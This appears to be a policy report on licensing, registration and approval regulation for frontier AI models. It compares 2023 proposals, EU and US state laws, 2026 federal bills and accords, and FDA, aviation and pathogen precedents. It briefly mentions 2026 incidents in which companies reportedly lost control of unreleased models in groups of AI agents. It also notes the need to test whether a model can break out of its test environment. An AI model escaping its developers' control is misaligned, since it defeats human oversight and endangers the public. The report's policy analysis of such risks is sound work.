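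Epoch AI also gave both models, and four others, tasks from its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) reported that none of the six, including the two leaders on the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Models can do equally well on the work tasks and still differ on the index, as happened in an earlier round in October. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on the work tasks, but *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) noted that GPT-6 Astra was ahead on the index.

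Benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for them. Epoch AI's work tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, but there are few of them. The October round had 11, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Each task therefore accounts for about nine points of the average, and different tasks could easily have separated the two models. None of this work was dangerous, and the results do not show which model would be more useful to an attacker. But they are a reason for a regulator not to assume that the model with the higher overall score is better at a particular kind of work.

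### Acting on an inconclusive result

Anthropic had to make a decision of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It applied stronger safeguards than it had used before, a tier it calls AI Safety Level 3, because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require them, though it had not established that it was. According to Zhang and colleagues, one factor was a set of trials in which Claude models noticeably helped novices with tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues criticized earlier trials in this field as very small, with as few as eight to ten participants.

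Under the four designations, an inconclusive result would have called for close monitoring and limits on who could get the weights. Anthropic instead released the model with safeguards against misuse, much as if tests had already shown a severe risk.

The laboratory trial began about a month later, and its participants could use Opus 4. They did not complete significantly more of the work than people without models, but this doesn't prove Anthropic wrong, because the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit and tested different skills.

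The decision was reasonable mainly because the safeguards might prevent a catastrophe if the model was as dangerous as Anthropic feared, and would otherwise only require some extra security and block some harmless requests by mistake. Applying the same reasoning to the rule against any release would have far greater drawbacks. Developers can rarely rule out severe risks from a highly capable new model, so a regulator who required them to do so could end up blocking nearly all such models, including many that would have done no serious harm.

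## Who would have had the power to refuse permission?

Anthropic decided for itself how to release Claude Opus 4, and no US law required it to ask permission. Anderljung and colleagues did not want to rely only on voluntary decisions like this. They described four ways to get developers to follow safety standards: voluntary certification, enforcement by a supervisory authority, a license to release a model widely, and a license to develop one. They thought governments might combine several of these, and they wrote mainly with the United States in mind.

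### From certificates to licenses

Under voluntary certification, an outside body checks whether a company follows agreed standards and certifies it if it does. Governments could set up such schemes or encourage industry groups to do so. A company without a certificate could still sell its models, though some customers might avoid it. Anderljung and colleagues thought certification would probably not be enough but was still worth having, because it could start quickly and would create the auditors and internal procedures that stricter rules would later need. Regulators often build on private standards. EU product-safety law, for example, has relied on technical standards since the 1980s to spell out what phrases like "sufficiently robust" mean in practice.

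The second option makes the standards compulsory and gives a supervisory authority the power to punish violations. The authority could demand information, inspect a company's offices, order audits and require reports of serious accidents. It could also name violators publicly and fine them. In the worst cases it could shut a company out of the market, though much of the harm would already have happened by then. The paper's example is a company that repeatedly releases models that greatly help cybercriminals, causes billions of dollars in damage and ignores explicit instructions from its regulator.

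The main argument for the third option, a license to deploy, is that a licensing authority can prevent violations, while supervisory authorities penalize them afterward. A developer would have to show that it had met a set of safety standards before releasing a frontier model widely, and keep meeting them to keep the license.

Under voluntary certification, a developer that skipped the outside testing a standard calls for might lose its certificate, but it could still release the model. A supervisory authority could fine the developer, perhaps after customers had been using the model for months. If the developer needed a license, it could not release the model until outsiders had tested it.

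If a supervisory authority were slow or understaffed, companies could sell models that nobody had checked. A licensing authority with the same problems would make developers wait, even if their models were safe.

### Why a release license might not be enough

A license to deploy would not cover anything that happens before wide release, including theft of the model. Anderljung and colleagues added that developers use new models internally, pay crowdworkers to test them and try them out on small groups of users, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some companies may never release a model at all, and instead use it privately to create intellectual property that they sell. A rule about wide release would not apply to them.

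Events in 2026 strengthened this argument. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations wrote to Senate leaders about that summer's incidents with groups of AI agents. They accused AI companies of not fully disclosing cases in which they had lost control of unreleased models, and asked for checks before companies use models internally as well as before they release them. A license to deploy would not have covered those unreleased models.

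The fourth option, a license to develop, would let officials refuse permission before a model was trained. To get a license, a developer might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of risks and incidents, and assess the risks of each new training run before starting it. Officials could check all of this without forecasting what the new model would be able to do, which nobody can do reliably. But they would mostly be judging the company, so a developer with excellent security and careful records could get permission to train a model that turned out to be very dangerous. A license to develop would therefore work best alongside a later decision about release.

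Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that governments require approval less often at the development stage, although they do in several fields involving dangerous objects or large investments. Another benefit they saw in oversight at this stage was that regulators would learn about new technology earlier and could update their rules sooner. They also suggested subsidies to help smaller companies pay for compliance.

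### The conditions for licensing

Anderljung and colleagues proposed licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of a sufficient chance of large-scale harm and other regulation seems inadequate. They suggested that governments start with standards and ways of getting information, such as disclosure rules, audits and whistleblower protection.

They also wanted governments to be ready before enforcing the rules strictly. Regulators would need tests good enough to support the standards, a process for updating the requirements, and staff who understood the newest models. Without such staff, officials would depend on the companies for information and might end up serving the companies' interests. Rules introduced too early could also lock in bad requirements or burden research that might make AI safer.

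These conditions are sensible, but they conflict. Governments are supposed to wait for evidence of serious danger before requiring licenses, but licenses are useful mainly because they work before harm occurs. Staffing a licensing agency also takes time, so a government that waited for clear evidence before hiring would probably be late. To be ready, a government would have to build much of the agency before it knew whether it needed one. Anderljung and colleagues partly allowed for this by urging governments to invest in expertise and tests immediately. They took no position on which new or existing agency should do the work.

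### Registration with an off-switch

In July 2023, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed a registry to give the government information about large models, not a veto over them. Hadfield (2026) restates the proposal in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* and explains how such a registry could still stop a model.

Developers' confidential reports would include the tests they had run and the risks they knew of, and the government could penalize incomplete or fraudulent reports. The three authors had suggested starting with models just beyond GPT-4, then the largest available, because governments knew least about models beyond the existing frontier. They did not claim that danger began at that size.

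Buyers would help enforce the rule. A business that bought a model, or access to one, would have to check that the model was registered, much as employers in many countries must check that a new employee is allowed to work there. Businesses that failed to check would face penalties. A foreign developer would therefore have to register if it wanted customers in the country, even if officials could not inspect its offices.

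Checks by buyers also turn the registry into what Hadfield calls an "off-switch". If one developer reports a dangerous capability that its competitors have not tested for, the government could suspend the registration of other models that might share it, and customers would have to stop using them. For this to work quickly, a customer's software might have to check a model's status every time it sent a request.

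An official who could suspend a model the day after its developer registered it would have much of the power of a licensing authority. The main difference is that the government would need a reason to take the model off the market, whereas under licensing the developer must first give the government a reason to allow it. The official's power would therefore depend on the legal grounds for suspension.

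The off-switch would work least well for models that people can download. A company running its own copy does not need to contact the developer, and Hadfield leaves open whether the rule should cover a business that uses a downloaded model only internally. A criminal would have no reason to check the registry. But officials could still use a registry to learn which downloadable models existed and what their makers knew about them.

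According to Hadfield, the US still has no registry specifically for AI. China requires registration for algorithms and chatbots.

### Several meanings of "licensing"

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed giving the power of refusal to an international organization that would certify countries, and to its member states, which would refuse certain imports from uncertified countries and might refuse to export specialized hardware to them. A careful developer in an uncertified country could therefore lose its foreign customers because its government had failed to regulate other companies.

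In December 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, recommended requiring regulators' approval for the riskiest foundation models before they reach the market. Developers would have to show that their models were safe.

In September 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for AI legislation that called for an independent body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Companies would have to test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group, and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the March 2023 pause letter, then backed a tiered version of licensing, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models.

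| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers the duty | Stage | What the decision-maker can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, supervisory authority | A government authority | Breaking a compulsory safety standard | Development or after release | Access to the market, in the worst cases |
| Anderljung and colleagues, licensing | A government authority | Work on a frontier model with a high enough risk | Before wide release, and perhaps before training | Permission to release or develop |
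| Hadfield and colleagues | A national registry | A model beyond the size of GPT-4 | Before deployment, with suspension possible later | Valid registration, which buyers must check |
| Microsoft | A new regulator | A highly capable model, or a data center that runs one | Development, deployment and operation | A license for the model or the data center |
| Trager and colleagues | An international body and its member states | A country's failure to meet international standards | Continuing review | Certification and trade |
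| Ada Lovelace Institute | A regulator | A high-risk foundation model that a developer wants to market | Before sale | Approval of the product |
| Blumenthal and Hawley | An independent oversight body | Developing a general-purpose model or one for high-risk uses | Development, with testing before deployment | A company's license |

In 2023, two people could both support "licensing" and want quite different laws. Anderljung and colleagues noted that a government could license either an activity or the company that carries it out. A company that releases four models a year might need four licenses if each release is licensed, but only one if the company is. Regulators could use a company license to respond to poor security or a record of hiding accidents. It would be less useful against a single dangerous model from a company with a good record, unless the license also required a decision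 on each release.

Some people used "licensing" for other rules. Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, who wanted "a licensing regime" that would let the government stop companies from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability. Developers would also have to guarantee a model's security before deploying it. A company could satisfy the first rule by selling access online and keeping the weights private, but that would not satisfy a regulator who wanted to approve every release. In the licensing section of their framework, Blumenthal and Hawley called for companies to "register".

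Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll that found 52% support for a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later survey that found 70%. Neither figure measures support for requiring a license to train a model, since approval in advance usually concerns a finished product.

### Duties without licenses in Europe and the states

Under the EU AI Act, a developer does not need a license or the European Commission's approval to train or release a general-purpose model. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that does not comply. These powers resemble those that Anderljung and colleagues described for a supervisory authority.

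California's SB 53 gives the state less power over a model. *What They Are Saying*, a press release Senator Scott Wiener's office issued while his bill awaited the governor's decision, described three main duties for the largest developers: publishing their safety and security protocols, reporting the most critical incidents and respecting new protections for whistleblowers. The state can seek fines if a developer breaks the law, including by failing to follow its own published framework. But SB 53 gives the state no general power to stop a release on the grounds that the developer's framework is too weak.

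New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, the laws in all three states center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They give officials and the public more information about the companies, and the 2023 papers agreed most on measures of this kind.

Whether that is enough depends partly on who writes the standards. In the September 2026 letter, ARI and its co-signatories asked Congress to let the government set binding standards, because they did not trust companies to write their own, and to require independent audits. Encode Justice, by then called Encode AI, and the Future of Life Institute both signed. The signatories described their requests as a minimum and did not ask for a federal license, though those two groups may still have wanted one.

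### Voluntary review in Washington

The US federal government considered a system closer to approval before release. In 2026 a presidential adviser compared the review of AI models with the approval of new drugs, which companies cannot sell without the government's permission. A draft executive order followed, but the administration withdrew it. The order that President Trump signed on June 2 provides for a much weaker, voluntary review. Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before release, and the order expressly does not create mandatory licensing.

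Thirty days may be enough for officials to find a serious weakness and warn the operators of important computer systems. But the order gives officials no power to make a developer delay the release further, and a developer can also decline to take part.

On September 29, six companies signed a further agreement with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists them as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

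The accord most resembles the first of the four options, voluntary certification, although it came from the White House. Outside auditors may find problems that a company's own staff missed or played down. But a company that receives a bad audit can still release its model unless its board or a law prevents it. The administration later gave developers until December 31 to hire their auditors. According to Open Magazine, the administration was also considering whether to make the commitments binding.

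### The bills before Congress

By September some senators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have given it this power and made AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so companies would have faced a stronger federal regulator but fewer rules from states such as California.

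Three months later, Congress had three main proposals for frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | Who evaluates models | Federal control over release |
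|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organizations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organizations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |

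The FRONTIER Act began as a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, who worked on it with Trahan, a Democrat. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, describes the July version as mainly a way for the government to get information, with an emergency power added. Developers that trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have had to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have had to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit.

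Registration under that bill therefore depended on a company's finances as well as its models. A company that spent $400 million a year would pass $1 billion in total during its third year, even if no single model cost nearly that much. Hadfield and her co-authors had wanted to register each large model, which would also have covered a smaller company that built one cheaply.

The July bill would have overridden state law in three areas. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

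Of the three, only the MONITOR Act would require a license in the ordinary sense. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the bill on December 3. In September, Schiff had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that truly independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising ideas, and that Congress should require them.

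Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. That may fairly describe how companies behave, if they are unwilling to release a model against the government's wishes, but the legal change would be large. Under the June order, a developer that disagrees with the government can release its model anyway, while under MONITOR it would have to persuade the regulator first.

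Even so, Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. Government evaluators would test models before developers used them internally, so the bill would cover some of the activity for which Anderljung and colleagues wanted to require a development license. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, could limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities or how many resources the company puts into developing them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

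A licensing law with easy conditions could leave a developer more freedom than a law that required no license but set demanding standards and placed inspectors in the developer's offices. A license would still give officials an advantage when the evidence is inconclusive, because a developer that had to prove its model met the standards could not release it while the question remained open. If officials only had the power to block a release, they would have to decide to use it, and might have to defend that decision in court.

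The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act describe its power to stop a model as a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger; civil penalties would apply to other violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use.

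None of the three proposals is law. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. If the SAFE AI Act passed, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues call that a very long wait, given how quickly AI is advancing.

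## Which existing systems of regulation did the papers copy?

Governments already require permission for many dangerous activities, and the 2023 papers cite several of these systems as precedents, usually in only a sentence or two. Shevlane and colleagues noted that safety rules in many industries depend on assessing new products, and named food, drugs, commercial airliners and cars. They used the comparison to support testing in general and did not describe how any of these industries tests its products.

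Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that governments license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, where a company usually needs permission before it starts and must then follow safety rules and report regularly to the government. They compared licensing a model's release to drug approval, since companies can sell a drug only after proper testing. For a license to develop a model, their examples were experimental aircraft and the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States.

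The papers' examples of penalties came from finance. Financial supervisors in the US and the EU publish their decisions against people who trade on inside information or manipulate markets. EU supervisors can withdraw a bank's license, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission can bar individuals from serving as directors or officers of public companies.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) quotes Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor who asked a congressional hearing for "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI", referring to the US Food and Drug Administration. Andrew Tutt had proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2016, before ChatGPT existed. Trager and colleagues modeled their international body on organizations that oversee civil aviation, shipping and action against financial crime. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) quotes Jason Matheny of RAND, who wanted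 cloud companies to identify customers who rent very large numbers of AI chips, much as banks must identify their customers.

| Part of the proposals | Existing system | Who cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing new models for risk | Food, drugs, airliners and cars | Shevlane and colleagues |
| A license before wide release | Drug approval | Anderljung and colleagues |
| Permission during development | Experimental aircraft; the Select Agent Program | Anderljung and colleagues |
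| Public naming, fines and loss of a license | Financial supervision | Anderljung and colleagues |
| Outside auditors who must sign off | Finance and construction | Anderljung and colleagues |
| Techniques for assessing risk | Aviation, nuclear power and other fields | Koessler and Schuett |
| Certification of countries | International bodies for aviation, shipping and financial crime | Trager and colleagues |
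| Identity checks on large buyers of computing power | Banking | Matheny |

The proposals therefore combined parts of several regulatory systems. Drug approval is the best known of these, but the core papers took little from it beyond the rule that a company must test a product before selling it. They did not adopt its trial phases or its standard of proof. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers show they had followed safety standards, whereas a drug company has to show that the drug itself is safe and works.

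### How a drug gets approved

Before a company tests a new drug on people in the US, it must apply to the FDA. The FDA says the application includes results from animal studies, information about manufacturing and a plan for the trials. The agency has 30 days to review it, which the University of Florida describes as protection for volunteers. The company cannot recruit anyone until those 30 days have passed or it has done what the FDA asks, according to Ohio State University's *Drug Development Process*. The voluntary review of AI models in President Trump's June 2026 order also lasts up to 30 days but includes no veto.

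The trials then take place in phases, for which the Ada Lovelace Institute gives typical figures.

| Phase | Volunteers | Length | What researchers study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 100 | Several months | Safety and dosage |
| 2 | Up to several hundred people with the disease | Up to two years | Whether the drug works, and its side effects |
| 3 | Up to 3,000 | One to four years | Whether it works in a larger group, and adverse reactions |

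After the trials, the company submits its data, and the FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. The FDA aims to act on at least 90% of standard applications within 10 months of receiving them, and its goal for priority drugs is six months.

Since 1962, US law has required substantial evidence that a drug is effective as well as safe. The FDA traditionally took this to mean at least two convincing trials, with exceptions, but in practice it has come to accept fewer. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one. By December 2026, Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* was advising companies on how to plan for a one-trial standard. Anyone who wants AI models to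 meet the FDA's standard of proof therefore has to say whether they mean the traditional standard or the more recent practice.

Once a drug is on sale, the FDA collects reports of adverse events and inspects factories. It can also require more studies, change the warnings on the label or take the drug off the market. But companies have less reason to cooperate once they can sell the product. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, for which companies had committed to 85 follow-up studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments and submitted another eight studies for review. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) likewise concludes that the agency's power drops significantly after a product enters the market. The 2023 proposals could face the same problem, because they relied on developers to keep testing their models after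 release.

### What makes a drug measurable

Every pill in a drug trial contains the same molecule, so researchers can combine the results from thousands of patients. AI models keep changing after they are tested, which makes their results harder to combine.

The company also states what the drug is for, so a trial of a blood-pressure drug does not have to show what the drug would do for every other disease. A foundation model has no such limited purpose, and criminals would ignore any purpose its developer stated.

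Doctors can count a trial's outcomes, such as deaths or heart attacks. When these take too long to appear, researchers may use a "surrogate endpoint", an earlier sign such as a shrinking tumor. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals for expanded uses, based on surrogate endpoints.

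Tests of whether AI helps people make weapons also have to use surrogates, because nobody can run a trial that ends in an attack. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, used tasks such as growing cells. Medical researchers can check whether patients whose tumors shrank lived longer, but AI researchers have no similar record of attacks against which to check their scores.

A drug trial usually has a control group, which the Florida Department of Health says receives a placebo or another drug for the same illness. Suppose 300 of 1,500 patients recover on a new drug and 225 of 1,500 recover on a placebo. Patients on the drug are then 1.33 times as likely to recover, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.14 to 1.56. Hong and colleagues used the same design to study AI and got almost the same estimate, but their confidence interval was about four times as wide because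 so few of their participants succeeded. AI testers can use control groups too, but they would need far more participants to match a drug trial's precision.

Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If 1,500 people take a drug and none of them has a particular side effect, researchers can say with 95% confidence only that it affects fewer than 1 person in 500. If a million patients then take the drug, up to 2,000 could still have the side effect. Regulators accept this risk partly because each case usually harms one patient, and they can withdraw the drug once a pattern appears. That reasoning would not apply to an engineered pandemic, because a single incident could harm many people.

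### Experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens

The US aviation regulator approves the design of an airliner after extensive tests. Each aircraft then needs its own certificate, and a major change to the design needs further approval. A new design has to fly before anyone can finish testing it, so US rules allow test flights under an experimental certificate. Under that certificate, the pilot must stay within an assigned area until tests show that the aircraft is controllable and has no hazardous features, and the operator may not carry paying passengers.

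Anderljung and colleagues cited this system because research and development can be dangerous in itself. The system is a good precedent for restricting how a company uses an unreleased model. However, officials can draw an aircraft's test area on a map, and an accident there will harm few people. An AI developer has to build the test area out of software and needs to find out, among other things, whether the model can break out of it.

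Under the Select Agent Program, most people who possess, use or transfer a listed pathogen or toxin must register with the government, follow rules for handling it and allow inspections. They must also carry out security assessments to keep dangerous people away from it, and the government keeps a database of who has which pathogens and toxins. The requirement is called registration, but it works as licensing because nobody covered by the program may keep a listed pathogen or toxin without the government's approval.

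The regulation of listed pathogens is the closest precedent for protecting model weights from theft. It helps little in deciding which models are dangerous, because officials list a pathogen when they already know what it can do. Weights are also easier to copy than a pathogen, and copying them leaves the original in place, so an inspector checking the stock would find nothing missing.

### Where Carpenter and Ezell find the comparison weak

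Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell, also at Harvard, use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a company needs a regulator's permission to take a further step, such as selling a product. The company must first run tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide. Drug companies run the required tests because they cannot sell the drug otherwise. They also try to keep the regulator's trust, because much of their future profit depends on drugs it has yet to approve.

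Carpenter and Ezell think FDA approval works for drugs because of conditions that frontier AI does not yet meet. The law can define a new drug by its molecule, but it has no equally clear way to define a dangerous AI model or to tell when a modified one counts as new. To pool accident reports as the FDA does for a drug, regulators would also have to decide when evidence about one model applies to another.

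Drugs and AI models also differ in the risk they pose if they never reach the market. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and endangers nobody, but someone could steal a withheld model, as Anderljung and colleagues also warned.

The harms of AI are also much harder to predict than those of drugs. Drug regulators know most of the ways a drug can hurt people. Researchers have studied liver damage for decades, for example, and can estimate how likely it is and what it leads to. People can list some of the harms AI might cause but can't say how probable they are, and there may be others nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn against adopting the strictest possible rule whenever someone can imagine a catastrophe, because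 people would respond to the danger and limit the damage.

A drug's side effects are mostly limited to the people who take it, but harm from an AI model can spread through connected systems and across borders. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think shared international rules would matter far more for AI than for drugs. A country with a strict approval system would still be exposed to models from countries without one, and its rules might encourage developers to move to those countries.

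Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that regulators would see enough of what developers do. Drug companies have departments that keep records for the FDA and deal with its staff. Doctors decide who gets a drug, and insurers may refuse to pay for an unapproved one. AI has few equivalents, and the company that offers a model to customers may lack the access or expertise to test it properly. Officials also need to know that the required tests took place, and AI developers faced nothing like the supervision that banks did. Carpenter and Ezell note that the government employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022 and collected hundreds or even thousands of figures on each bank every quarter.

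Secret development is another risk, but Carpenter and Ezell are more hopeful about it because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that cloud companies or regulators may be able to detect it. Detection would become harder if better algorithms let many small laboratories build dangerous models.

They consider enforcement one of the two greatest obstacles. The other, perhaps more important, is that approval regulation depends on large samples and well-defined risks, which AI evaluations lack.

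### What they would keep

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. The FDA's powers took decades to develop. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but companies did not need approval to sell them. In 1937 a medicine made with an untested, toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required drugs to be reviewed before sale. In 1962 it required companies to prove that their drugs work. Over the same period, scientists developed the statistics and trial methods that made such proof possible.

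Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulation could develop in a similar way. Governments could start with registration, reporting of test results and a system for recording incidents, and use what they learn to decide which risks they can measure. They could also compare the results of different countries' rules. Different rules need not lead countries to compete by weakening them. Europe's drug regulation, for example, was once less strict than America's and later became stricter.

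This agrees with the advice of Anderljung and colleagues to begin with standards and information. Its main drawback, which Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that the worst harms might occur before regulators had learned enough, and might be hard to recover from. Congress could learn from the 1937 poisonings because their damage was limited.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's case for the FDA

The Ada Lovelace Institute was more confident that the FDA's methods could transfer. It interviewed 20 experts and reviewed earlier research, concentrating on the riskiest class of medical devices, which includes some software. This strengthens the comparison with AI, because medical software can also change after approval. A company can agree on a plan for future changes with the FDA, then make those changes without applying again unless it wants to sell the product for a new use. An AI developer could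 have a similar plan for small updates, although someone would have to decide how much retraining the plan allowed.

The institute credits the FDA's success to a combination of features. The agency examines risky and novel products most closely, talks to companies from early in development and can demand extensive records. It balances safety against access to useful treatments. Above all, a company must prove that its product meets the agency's standards before selling it, which gives the company a strong reason to help the regulator understand the product.

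The institute therefore thought that approval could help create the knowledge that Carpenter and Ezell worried was missing. A regulator would begin with light requirements for approval and strong requirements for disclosure, then set fixed thresholds once experts had agreed on tests. Developers would need approval for the foundation model itself and for its use in some critical or high-risk areas. The AI Now Institute similarly cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out.

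This is a good argument for making developers produce evidence, but a weaker one for giving officials a veto immediately, because they would have little basis for approving or rejecting a model until experts agreed on thresholds. The institute concedes that the FDA mostly judges products in narrow settings. In its hypothetical example, software guides a robotic arm to a vein to take blood, and the company tests it on 50 patients in each of 15 facilities. Anyone can see whether the arm found the vein, whereas a foundation model has no single task to check.

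The institute also describes a weakness in the FDA's shortcut for devices that resemble ones already on the market. Each new device may differ only slightly from the last, but after several generations the latest can be very different from anything the agency fully reviewed. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a similar shortcut, which would exempt planned models that seemed weaker than ones already shown to be safe.

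A later report from the Ada Lovelace Institute found that evaluations alone are not enough to determine whether products built on foundation models are safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. This finding also makes the institute's proposal for the foundation model harder to carry out. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style approval fits specific applications best, because a regulator can then check whether a product does its job safely. For the underlying models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators deal with risks to the whole financial system.

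### Which comparison fits which proposal

Drug approval best shows how a regulator's power to refuse approval makes companies produce evidence, but it is a poor guide to how reliable that evidence would be for AI. Each of the other systems resembles a narrower part of the proposals.

| Existing system | Where it fits best | What it had that AI lacked in 2023 | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
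| Drug approval | Tests before wide release | Fixed products, large controlled trials and outcomes tied to real harm | A few controlled trials, mostly small; no record of harm against which to check scores |
| Experimental aircraft | Limits on unreleased models | Legal restrictions on tests, and a safe place to run them | Better simulated environments, but US developers mostly set their own limits on internal use |
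| Select Agent Program | Protection of dangerous models from theft | An official list of dangerous items, with inspections | Security duties in the EU; a voluntary US scheme that classifies models by cyber ability |
| Financial supervision | Oversight of companies, and penalties | Regular data, many examiners and the power to revoke a license | Fines in the EU and incident reports in some US states, but no similar force of examiners |

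AI testing has improved most where researchers could make progress without new laws, such as in building realistic simulations, and least where it needs many people as trial volunteers or government inspectors. Even established regulators struggle to keep enough staff. The FDA had about 18,000 employees in 2022, but *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies by November 2026, after a mass departure the year before.

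## Would licensing have reduced the danger or protected the largest companies?

A fully staffed licensing agency could still fail if the most dangerous developers ignored it. It could also do harm by protecting licensed companies from competition. Critics were already making both objections, sometimes in the same article, by the time Anderljung and colleagues published their paper in July 2023.

### Enforcement when training gets cheaper

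In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) compared licensing to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. A license restrains only developers who apply for one, so a government has to find those who don't. It could monitor data centers for large training runs, but the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling, so it would have to monitor smaller and smaller customers in more and more countries. They concluded that licensing would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few years at most.

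Their evidence was that training an image-recognition model to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, with the cost halving about every 15 months. At that rate, a $100 million model would cost $1 million after eight and a half years. They also estimated that Falcon, one of the best downloadable language models of the time, had cost less than $1 million. Training it took 384 chips 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. That would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the hourly prices they list, so their estimate holds only for prices near the bottom of the range.

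Anderljung and colleagues had acknowledged this problem. Their plan relied partly on highly capable models remaining expensive to build. If millions of people could build one, they wrote, governments might need to focus on regulating how people use models and defending against dangerous uses. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how long licensing could delay the spread of a dangerous capability, and whether the delay was worth the drawbacks of licensing.

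Since then, the most advanced models have become more expensive to train. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford, projected that the largest training runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive known run by July 2026 had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4.

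Catching up with the leading AI developers is much cheaper than being one of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, with only a tenth of it going to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating data and other research. A competitor that learns which methods worked can avoid much of that research spending.

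Epoch AI's data on individual models show how capable a trailing developer's model can be with little compute. "Open" here means anyone can download the weights.

| Model | Released | Weights | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Score on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 126 |
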